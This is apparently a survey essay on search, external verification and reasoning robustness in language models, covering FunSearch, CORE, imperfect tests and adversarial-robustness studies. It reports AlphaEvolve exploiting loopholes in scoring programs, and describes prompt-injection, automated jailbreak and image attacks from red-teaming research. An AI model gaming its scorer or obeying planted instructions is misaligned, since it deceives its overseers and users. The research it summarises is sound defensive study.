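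According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), two Lean provers have since each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, and provers have also formalised solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

### Search scored by running code

Running code can also measure how good a candidate is. *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) introduced FunSearch, in which the user supplies a program that scores solutions. The system gives a language model some of the best programs found so far, and the model writes a new one. The system then runs the new program, scores its output, and keeps the program for later rounds if it works.

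FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, where no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, it found a cap set of 512 points, when the largest known had 496. Any two points determine the third on their line, so a program can confirm the result by checking, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that the third point is not in the set. This proves that a cap set of 512 points exists but does not rule out a larger one.

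AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, extends the method from short functions to whole programs. Its results include a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969 requires.

In both systems, a strange idea survives if it scores well, even if the language model would have rated it poorly. But the search also exploits any difference between the score and what its designers wanted. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025), who applied AlphaEvolve to many mathematical problems, report that AlphaEvolve found loopholes in their scoring programs. For instance, a program might check only a limited number of points for a condition that has to hold everywhere. The scoring program doesn't share the model's errors, but it has errors of its own, which a longer search is more likely to find.

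### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, the model attempted about 4,000 problems, and about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation.

OpenAI's release of ten results in August 2026 included a Lean proof for every argument. The model itself wrote these proofs, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Lean checks the reasoning no matter who wrote the proof, so readers don't have to trust the model's reasoning. They do have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the theorem in the manuscript, because if a model also translates the theorem, it may misstate it. Lean also doesn't check whether the theorem is new or important.

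The remaining 58% of the main results in October have no such check, and errors soon emerged. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three preprints within 24 hours and revised 14 others. One of the three contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on it. Lean would have rejected a faithful transcription of the faulty argument. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

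Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that nobody has verified in Lean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

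The release is better evidence about checking than about explicit search. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told Scientific American nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. It also reports that Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until others can replicate the results. If the claim is true, the system did not generate many complete proofs and choose among them, though the agent may have tried several approaches as it worked.

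### Letting a certified failure direct the search

A check is more useful if it identifies which earlier decisions caused a failure as well as rejecting the candidate. Suppose a system makes five decisions in turn, with three options for each, and the first two choices are incompatible, but the conflict appears only at the fifth. A search that always revises the latest decision may try all 27 combinations of the last three before it changes the second. Solvers for logic puzzles and scheduling problems have long avoided this by backjumping, or returning directly to the latest decision that contributed to the conflict.

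*CORE* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies backjumping to language models. The model proposes one decision at a time. When the checker rejects one, it returns a conflict core, a set of decisions that can't all appear together in any valid solution. The system goes back to the latest decision in the core, chooses differently, and stores the core so it never tries the same combination again.

One of their examples is the game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 1, 3, 4 and 6, the model might start with 1 + 3 = 4, continue with 4 + 6 = 10, and finish with 4 + 10 = 14. An exhaustive check shows that the numbers left after the first step, 4, 4 and 6, can't make 24. The core therefore contains only the first step, and the system returns to that step without trying alternatives to the second. A different start leads to the solution, 6 / (1 − 3/4)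 = 24.

The exhaustive check is essential because a core has to rule out every continuation, and a total of 14 shows only that one continuation failed. If the checker can't establish that they all fail, the system isn't allowed to store the conflict as certain and goes back one decision at a time.

Song and colleagues prove that this search never discards a valid solution and always finds one if any exists, provided that the checker is sound, the number of possible decisions is finite, the model eventually proposes every legal option, and the budget doesn't run out. A language model that samples four options per decision, as in their experiments, doesn't meet the third condition. The search may then fail to find a valid solution, although conflicts still never exclude one.

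The first test of the method used no language model. The task was to colour the points of a network in three colours so that connected points differ. A simple program proposed colours and tried a known correct colour first 30% of the time. With 30 points, the median number of checks fell from 223.5 with step-by-step backtracking to 147 with backjumping, and to 134.5 when the system also stored conflicts. With 18 points, the results hardly differed because the search seldom had to backtrack. In a smaller test with 30 points, the complete method needed a median of 135 checks when the program tried the known colour first 10% of the time, and 90.5 when it did so 60% of the time. Poor proposals made the search slower, but it could still recover because the check was exact and the list of options was complete.

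Song and colleagues compared CORE on language models with Tree of Thoughts, a beam search over reasoning steps, and gave both methods the same cap on checks. The table shows the percentage of problems that two small models solved.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B, Tree of Thoughts | Qwen2.5-7B, CORE | Qwen3-8B, Tree of Thoughts | Qwen3-8B, CORE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School maths | 82.0 | 83.8 | 93.2 | 93.8 |
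| Competition maths | 55.4 | 58.6 | 82.8 | 85.2 |
| Coding | 70.1 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 76.2 |
| Game of 24 | 88.0 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 67.0 | 73.0 | 69.5 | 74.5 |

CORE gained most in the game of 24 and Blocksworld, where a program can check every step exactly. In the maths tasks, the checker could verify equations but not reasoning in words. CORE also used fewer checks, averaging 10.9 per problem with Qwen2.5 compared with 18.6 for Tree of Thoughts.

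These gains are small given the number of problems tested, and Song and colleagues give no error bars. With 200 Blocksworld problems, a difference of six points is about 1.3 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent. The published algorithm also resumes the search whenever a complete answer fails the final scoring. In the maths tasks, the final scoring compares the answer with the known solution, which a system in ordinary use wouldn't have. If the experiments followed the algorithm exactly, the maths scores overstate what CORE could achieve in practice.

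### The case for external critics

Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) argued for this division of labour in *LLMs Can't Plan, but Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They hold that a language model can neither guarantee a correct plan nor reliably check its own. In their view, a model asked to check a plan retrieves something that resembles a verdict instead of carrying out the check. They argue that it therefore doesn't benefit from checking a plan usually being easier than finding one, which is the reason some researchers expect self-checking to work.

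In one design, the model proposes a plan and a set of external critics checks it. Their objections go into the next prompt, and the loop ends when every critic accepts the plan. The final plan is therefore correct by the critics' standards, regardless of the model's own judgement. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 82% of problems within 15 rounds of criticism from a plan checker. When the experimenters replaced the familiar names of objects and actions with obscure ones, it solved only about 10%. The rules and the checker's ability were the same, so the drop came from the model's proposals.

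Self-checking has some value, since Qi and colleagues' small model got better at logic puzzles by training on its own verdicts. But improvement on average doesn't provide the guarantee that Kambhampati and colleagues want.

Another reply is that unsound criticism can still guide a search if it never permanently excludes an option. When Song and colleagues let CORE use uncertified guesses about the cause of a failure, the average success rate with Qwen2.5 was 74.9%, close to the 75.9% with certified conflicts, but the search needed 31% more checks. This result supports using a learned critic to decide what to try next and a sound critic to decide what to accept.

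The most serious practical objection is that few tasks have a sound critic. A program can check whether a travel plan fits a budget, but not whether the traveller will enjoy it. Many other tasks have only partial checks, so it matters how many wrong answers pass.

### Tests that pass wrong answers

A program that passes its tests may still fail on inputs the tests don't cover. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *Inference Scaling fLaws* that when a system keeps sampling programs until one passes, an imperfect test sets a ceiling on accuracy that more sampling can't raise.

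The ceiling follows from the previous section's formula for the accuracy of accepted answers. Suppose a test passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 10% of the time, 1,000 answers will include 100 right ones, which all pass, and 900 wrong ones, of which 45 pass. An answer that passes is therefore correct with probability 100/145, or 69%. If the model is right only 1% of the time, 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones pass, so the probability falls to 17%.

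| Samples allowed | Model right 10% of the time: correct / wrong answer returned | Model right 1% of the time: correct / wrong answer returned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% / 4.5% | 1% / 5% |
| 10 | 55% / 25% | 8% / 38% |
| 100 | 69% / 31% | 17% / 83% |

More samples make it more likely that some answer passes the test, but they don't change the proportion of passing answers that are correct. Problems that are harder for the model need a stricter test to keep that proportion high. For 95% of passing answers to be correct, the test could pass at most about one wrong answer in 170 if the model is right 10% of the time, and about one in 1,900 if it is right 1% of the time.

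Stroebl and colleagues tested this on two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests to select programs and more extensive tests to check which were correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but were wrong. Resampling from a weak model therefore couldn't match a single answer from a sufficiently strong one, even with unlimited attempts.

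They also found that the best number of samples can be very low when returning a wrong program is worse than returning none. For example, suppose each sample from a model has a 50% chance of being correct on half the problems and no chance on the rest, and the test again passes 5% of wrong answers. With up to five samples per problem, the system returns a correct answer to 46.5% of problems and a wrong one to 13.6%. With up to 100, it returns a correct answer to 47.6% and a wrong one to 52.1%. Five samples are enough to solve almost all the solvable problems, so further samples mostly give wrong answers to the impossible ones more chances to pass.

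The ceiling applies to resampling with a fixed test. Better proposals raise it, and so do additional tests that catch different errors. People have usually had to write those tests, but Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) tried to automate the writing in *AutoPyVerifier*. Their system starts with a set of answers marked right or wrong. A language model writes short Python programs to tell the two apart, then revises them using examples of wrong answers that passed and right ones that failed. A search over these revisions keeps the most accurate set of one to six programs.

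Accuracy here means the F1 score, which combines the share of passing answers that are right with the share of right answers that pass. On coding problems, the checks written by GPT-5.4 improved from 47.4 to 79.6 out of 100, while those written by Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at 37.8. If the two shares are equal, a score of 80 still means that one passing answer in five is wrong. The scores are probably too high, because the system chose its checks using the same marked answers used to score them, and the table reports the best run.

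All these checks were learned from GPT-4.1's answers. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka applied them unchanged to answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4's coding checks scored 78.7, almost as high as before. Its checks for a task that requires calling software functions fell from 85.1 to 49.7, and may have relied on mistakes typical of GPT-4.1.

Writing such a check involves learned judgement, even though running it does not. A model that omits the case of an even number of values from a program for the median might also omit it from the tests, and the faulty program would pass. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's system can discover such an omission if the marked answers include an example of it. Those marks come from the benchmark's evaluator, so the correction still depends on information from outside the model.

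## Longer reasoning on inputs unlike the training data

Most questions have no external check. On these, a reasoning model given more time can test its first judgement only against more of its own text, and the network that writes this text may already have misread the input. The risk is greatest when the input is unfamiliar or designed to mislead.

A single long chain of thought is not explicit search, and a system that kept several chains might recover from a wrong idea in one of them. But every chain depends on how the network represents the input, so experiments on single chains are most informative about representation, one of the three ways search can inherit a model's errors.

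### Reasoning effort as a defence

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning protects a model from attack. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, early reasoning models that newer ones have since overtaken. They varied how much reasoning they requested using the same setting that improves the models' ordinary performance, and did not train the models to resist these attacks.

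Most of the tasks had one right answer and a clear rule. In one group, the model solved a maths problem while a passage it had been told to ignore pushed it towards a particular wrong answer. In another, it answered a factual question from a web page where the attacker had planted instructions. Some attacks used long misleading passages, and others used an automated attacker that revised its approach after each failure. The strongest attacks directly changed the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which an ordinary user can't do.

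When the attacker's passage had a fixed length, the attack's success rate on the maths problems fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. In some cases the rate first rose, apparently because a model with very little time couldn't do what the attacker wanted. On the web pages, the success rate reached zero in most settings. Longer reasoning also helped against direct changes to the internal numbers, although strong enough changes still often worked.

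These inputs were strange as a whole, but the model could already multiply and follow an instruction to ignore something. In one published chain of thought, the model considers the attacker's answer, recalls the instruction and then does the multiplication. This fits the argument for search, because reasoning brings up an objection to a tempting answer and the model can recognise that objection as decisive.

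Longer reasoning did little against harmful requests. An automated attacker could reword such a request until it was unclear whether the policy forbade an answer, which more reasoning can't settle. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the policy and the program that graded the answers.

Altered images were the other exception. An attacker can change the pixels of a photograph so slightly that people barely notice, yet a model no longer recognises the object. Longer reasoning only slightly improved the accuracy of a version of o1 that accepts images. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacks' success rate fell from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning.

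Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. On average they needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, while the three levels in between hardly differed (15.6 to 16.8). Zaremba and colleagues then tried each successful attack on the other four levels. These attacks worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of reasoning, because the attacks tried on the highest level had all succeeded against less reasoning, while those tried on the lowest had all succeeded against more.

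Requesting more reasoning is also different from getting an unusually long chain of reasoning. At every requested level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases with reasoning of median length. In the longest cases, the model seemed stuck in unproductive loops. The long reasoning may have caused the failures, or a confusing input may have caused both.

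### Later models

The benefit also appears in smaller, openly available models. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them with between 100 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. Harmful requests were again an exception, as longer reasoning changed the results little in either direction. The paper also found that longer reasoning makes a model less secure if attackers can see the reasoning, because each additional token is another chance to reveal a secret or write something harmful.

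*Climbing the Hill* (2026) found a much smaller effect for GPT-5.6-Terra, a 2026 model. An attacker that had trained against this model succeeded on 19.4% of single attempts at low reasoning effort and 17.6% at high effort. These results can't be compared directly with those for o1 because the tasks differ. Still, the attacks on KataGo also showed that an opponent that trains against a system can find weaknesses that more computation barely reduces.

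### Why reasoning helps some models more than others

McDonald and colleagues hypothesise that inference compute adds more robustness the better a model's training data reflects the components of the attacked input. A model can then handle an unfamiliar combination by applying what it learned about each component. This would explain both the successes and the failure on images. The components of the maths tasks were familiar from training, but the pattern of pixels in an altered photograph is itself unfamiliar, so the image encoder (the network that turns pixels into something the language model can use) may misrepresent the picture.

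One of their examples shows how this affects reasoning. Three vision models described an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then chose a label from each description alone, once with little reasoning and once with a lot. The least robust vision model described an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" both times. The second described a black duck, and Claude chose "drake" both times. The most robust described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude chose the wrong bird with little reasoning but correctly chose the coot with a lot. More reasoning also brought no improvement across the whole set of altered images when the descriptions came from the least robust model.

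All three vision models are versions of LLaVA, which joins an image encoder to a language model. They differ in how much training they had on altered images:

- LLaVA-v1.5, with low robustness, had none.
- FARE-LLaVA-v1.5, with medium robustness, has an encoder that its developers fine-tuned on slightly altered images.
- Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5, with high robustness, met stronger alterations both when its encoder learned from web-scale data and when the full model learned to follow instructions about images.

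On altered versions of four standard benchmarks, their average scores were 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5.

McDonald and colleagues first tested whether an explicit instruction helps a model resist an attack. Each model had to describe a picture containing misleading text, which the instruction told it to disregard. An attacker with full access to the model then adjusted the pixels to make the model more likely to write a target sentence. The table gives the attacker's loss after 300 adjustments. A higher loss means the model is less likely to write the target sentence.

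| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low robustness | 2.0 | the attack succeeded |
| Medium robustness | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| High robustness | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction clearly helped only the most robust model, and only when the researchers had written the start of each answer themselves. This start correctly described the picture, so the model could follow the instruction simply by stopping. Without this start, the instruction made little difference to any model. When the researchers replaced the start with random words, the most robust model's loss rose only from 11.3 to 12.3. Each figure is an average of just two runs.

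In a second test, they repeated a defensive instruction up to five times, as a crude way to use more computation. They counted how many adjustments the attacker needed to make the model give a wrong answer about an object's shape, colour or texture.

| Model | Smaller alterations, no instruction → five repetitions | Larger alterations, no instruction → five repetitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low robustness | 5.7 → 7.0 | 6.2 → 7.4 |
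| Medium robustness | 18.8 → 27.2 | 6.7 → 9.2 |
| High robustness | no success within 100 | 25.4 → 63.2 |

The results fit the hypothesis, since the most robust model gained most and the medium one gained more when the alterations were closer to those in its training. But the repeated text described the object correctly, so it gave the model the answer as well as more to process. Showing the text once produced two thirds of the most robust model's gain (25.4 to 50.8), and the further rise to 63.2 from repeating it is small compared with the uncertainty. The results are weak evidence about longer reasoning, because a model that reasons has to work out the description for itself.

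### Chain of thought on altered photographs

A third test, by McDonald and colleagues, comes closer. It used 200 photographs that an earlier group had altered to fool Google's Bard, the same set the OpenAI team used. Each model labelled the photographs either immediately or after writing out a description and some thoughts. The table shows percentage accuracy without and with this chain of thought. The three LLaVA models chose from 30 labels and the two larger models from 1,000, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

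| Model | Ordinary photographs | Altered photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-v1.5 (low) | 69.5 → 82.0 | 38.0 → 44.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 (medium) | 61.5 → 71.0 | 56.0 → 65.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 (high) | 62.0 → 72.5 | 62.0 → 73.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5 → 68.5 | 27.0 → 27.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0 → 67.5 | 13.0 → 18.0 |

Chain of thought helped the two models with robust training as much on altered photographs as on ordinary ones. It helped the other three about half as much on altered photographs as on ordinary ones, or less. The two largest models were among these three and gained little, so size did not make up for the lack of robust training.

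McDonald and colleagues report that only the models with robust training benefited significantly from longer reasoning on altered photographs. This finding depends on their strict significance threshold of 0.01, since the gains of LLaVA-v1.5 (p = 0.042) and Qwen (p = 0.013) would pass the usual 0.05. The difference between a gain of 6.5 points and one of 9.5 is also just six photographs out of 200, which chance could easily produce. The results support the claim that reasoning helps less when the encoder is easily fooled, but they don't show that it gives no help.

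### Hardening only the image encoder

The three LLaVA models differ in more than their robustness, because their developers trained them on different data. McDonald and colleagues therefore also changed a single part of one model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, which had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned its image encoder on altered images and left the language model that does the reasoning unchanged. They then set the exact number of reasoning tokens, up to thousands per photograph, and averaged the results over 30 runs.

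Longer reasoning significantly improved accuracy on the altered photographs with the hardened encoder, but did little with the original one. For one photograph of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the hardened model's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens. The original model's reasoning mentioned it four times and stated that it was absent, and the model gave a wrong answer.

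This tests the inherited-frame claim directly because it separates the reasoning from the representation it works on. The prompt listed every possible label, so the right answer was always among the options. The reasoner and the amount of reasoning were the same in both conditions. Since changing only the encoder made longer reasoning useful, the original encoder must have been limiting it. The same limit would apply to any search that runs the photograph through that encoder only once, much as MuZero encodes the real situation only at the root of its tree.

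The size of the effect could have other explanations. The attackers altered these photographs to fool ordinary encoders, and a hardened encoder may be immune to them. Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 was almost as accurate on altered photographs as on ordinary ones, which suggests that the altered photographs were effectively ordinary inputs for this model. Chain of thought would then have given it the usual benefit, with no special effect on robustness. Photographs altered to fool the hardened encoder could still lower the model's accuracy.

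Another possibility is that reasoning adds most at middling levels of accuracy. McDonald and colleagues hardened several versions of the encoder. The versions trained on the smallest alterations did better on the attacked photographs with almost no reasoning, but improved less when given more of it. Their training may already have provided most of what reasoning could add. A more robust model therefore doesn't always gain more from reasoning, although the simplest reading of the hypothesis predicts that it would.

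The word "components" also makes the hypothesis somewhat harder to refute. McDonald and colleagues mostly infer how well training covered an input from the kind of robust training the model had, and they have no separate measure of the input's components. Their comparison of smaller and larger alterations helps, because they could set the size of an alteration in advance.

### Chains of thought outside their training data

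Reasoning can also fail on unfamiliar inputs without an attacker. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on an artificial task so that the researchers knew exactly what the training data contained. The task used two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. The first operation turns FROG into SEBT, and the second turns SEBT into EBTS. The models learned to write out the intermediate string before the answer.

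On combinations of operations from training, the models were right every time. When models trained on three of the four possible pairs of operations were tested on the fourth, which applied the second operation twice, their intermediate steps were always correct, but only 0.01% of their final answers were. Models that had learned the two operations in only one order were tested on the reverse order, and they got every answer right but always used the wrong steps. The order doesn't affect the result, so the familiar steps happened to lead to the right answer. In both cases the models seem to have followed the nearest pattern from training.

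Length had a similar effect. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and sometimes added or dropped letters to make them four letters long.

Zhao and colleagues support their account with a bound on the average error on new inputs:

R(test) ≤ R(train) + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here R is the average loss, B is the largest possible loss and n is the number of training examples. Δ measures how far the test distribution differs from the training distribution, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It is uninformative for the experiment with the unseen pair, because that pair never occurs in training, so Δ is 1 and the bound exceeds 2B, while the loss can never exceed B. The bound allows complete failure on that pair but doesn't predict it. It also applies to any learned model, whether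 or not the model reasons.

The main objection is that these models were small and trained only on this task. A model trained on much of the internet has been exposed to far more operations and ways to combine them. Zhao and colleagues partly answer this objection. Their models ranged from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and behaved similarly at every size, as did the existing models LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B after fine-tuning on the task. But that fine-tuning was also narrow, so the results can't show how often large models encounter problems truly unlike their training data in ordinary use.

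The models also quickly learned to handle the previously unseen combinations when these made up about 0.015% of the data in further training. They had needed only a small amount of evidence about how the operations combine, but writing out the steps didn't provide it.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which full-sized reasoning models do worse when they reason longer (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*). On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. The team therefore designed its own tasks, which show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

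The simplest task describes two objects, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statistics or computer code, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning. As it reasoned longer, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the statistics and about 80% with the code. With a larger reasoning budget, OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable with the statistics and improved with the code. When models failed, they often considered the simple answer in their reasoning, then went back to the irrelevant material.

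Familiar wording could also mislead models. The team wrote trivial questions that looked like famous puzzles. One mentions the chance that people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the puzzle and began to solve it. When the team added more irrelevant material, o3 became more accurate, probably because the puzzle was harder to recognise. Similarly, a familiar solution can keep chess experts from seeing a better one.

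In a third task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73, and Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours when it answered without extended reasoning. With more reasoning, it gave increasing weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little, and its predictions got worse. Giving the model a few examples of real students with their grades, information it couldn't have produced by thinking longer, largely corrected this.

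The apparent harm from longer reasoning depended on how the team measured it. In one set of tests, they requested different amounts of reasoning. In the other, they had each model answer each question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones, which usually showed a stronger effect. When questions included five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but it did not fall this way when the team set the amount of reasoning. On logic puzzles with many clues, all the models did worse in their longer answers, while requests for more reasoning had mixed effects.

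The second method can't show whether longer reasoning causes errors or only accompanies them. Suppose an early distraction makes some of a model's attempts both longer and wrong. Cutting those attempts short would not necessarily have made them right. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) reports a related problem with methods that discard low-confidence chains: in the chains it examined, much of what these methods detect is length. A system that prefers short chains may therefore choose well even if the extra reasoning did no harm.

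The tests with a requested reasoning budget are better evidence of harm. Accuracy fell in several of them, which counts against the view that longer reasoning always makes a judgement more reliable. They are weaker evidence about explicit search, because a vote among several reasoning chains could correct the error unless the wording reliably triggers the same memorised solution.

### Whether reasoning improves confidence

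Reasoning might make a model more reliable without making it more accurate, if it improves the model's estimates of how likely its answers are to be right. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.25 if its stated confidence is always 90%, and 0.21 if it is always 70%.

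*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with versions that don't reason at length, on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, one reasoning model was hardly more accurate than its counterpart (72.7% against 71.8%), but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 4 percentage points, compared with 13 for the counterpart. The published tables give identical figures for two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3, which looks like a copying error, so there may be fewer than 36 real comparisons.

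Tests that vary the amount of reasoning within one model are less favourable. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 200 new questions, half of which ask for facts that reasoning can't supply, such as a particular word in a book or the colour of a kiosk on a certain day. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard level and 0.121 at high effort. Going from low to standard effort seems to have helped and going higher did not, though with 200 questions even the first difference is uncertain. The paper also cites an earlier benchmark on which training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer unanswerable questions.

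Longer reasoning may make a model overconfident on misleading questions. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that a larger reasoning budget can raise small models' confidence more than their accuracy on problems with a built-in trap, but does not claim that this holds generally. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites a similar result by Lacombe and colleagues, in which accuracy fell sharply with more reasoning while confidence remained high.

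These findings are compatible because they concern different questions and comparisons. Yoon and colleagues' results also suggest that reasoning should help when it explores alternatives or reconsiders earlier steps. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as their chains went on, and became significantly worse when the researchers removed the parts that did either. Asking the models to reason about their own confidence helped much less. Models without reasoning training also improved when examples led them to explore alternatives.

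This is the closest these experiments come to supporting explicit search. Comparing an answer with a plausible alternative gives a model evidence about how likely the answer is to be right, and its confidence can fall if the alternative looks nearly as good. On a trap question, the model may never treat the right answer as a plausible alternative, and further reasoning then only adds arguments for the wrong one.
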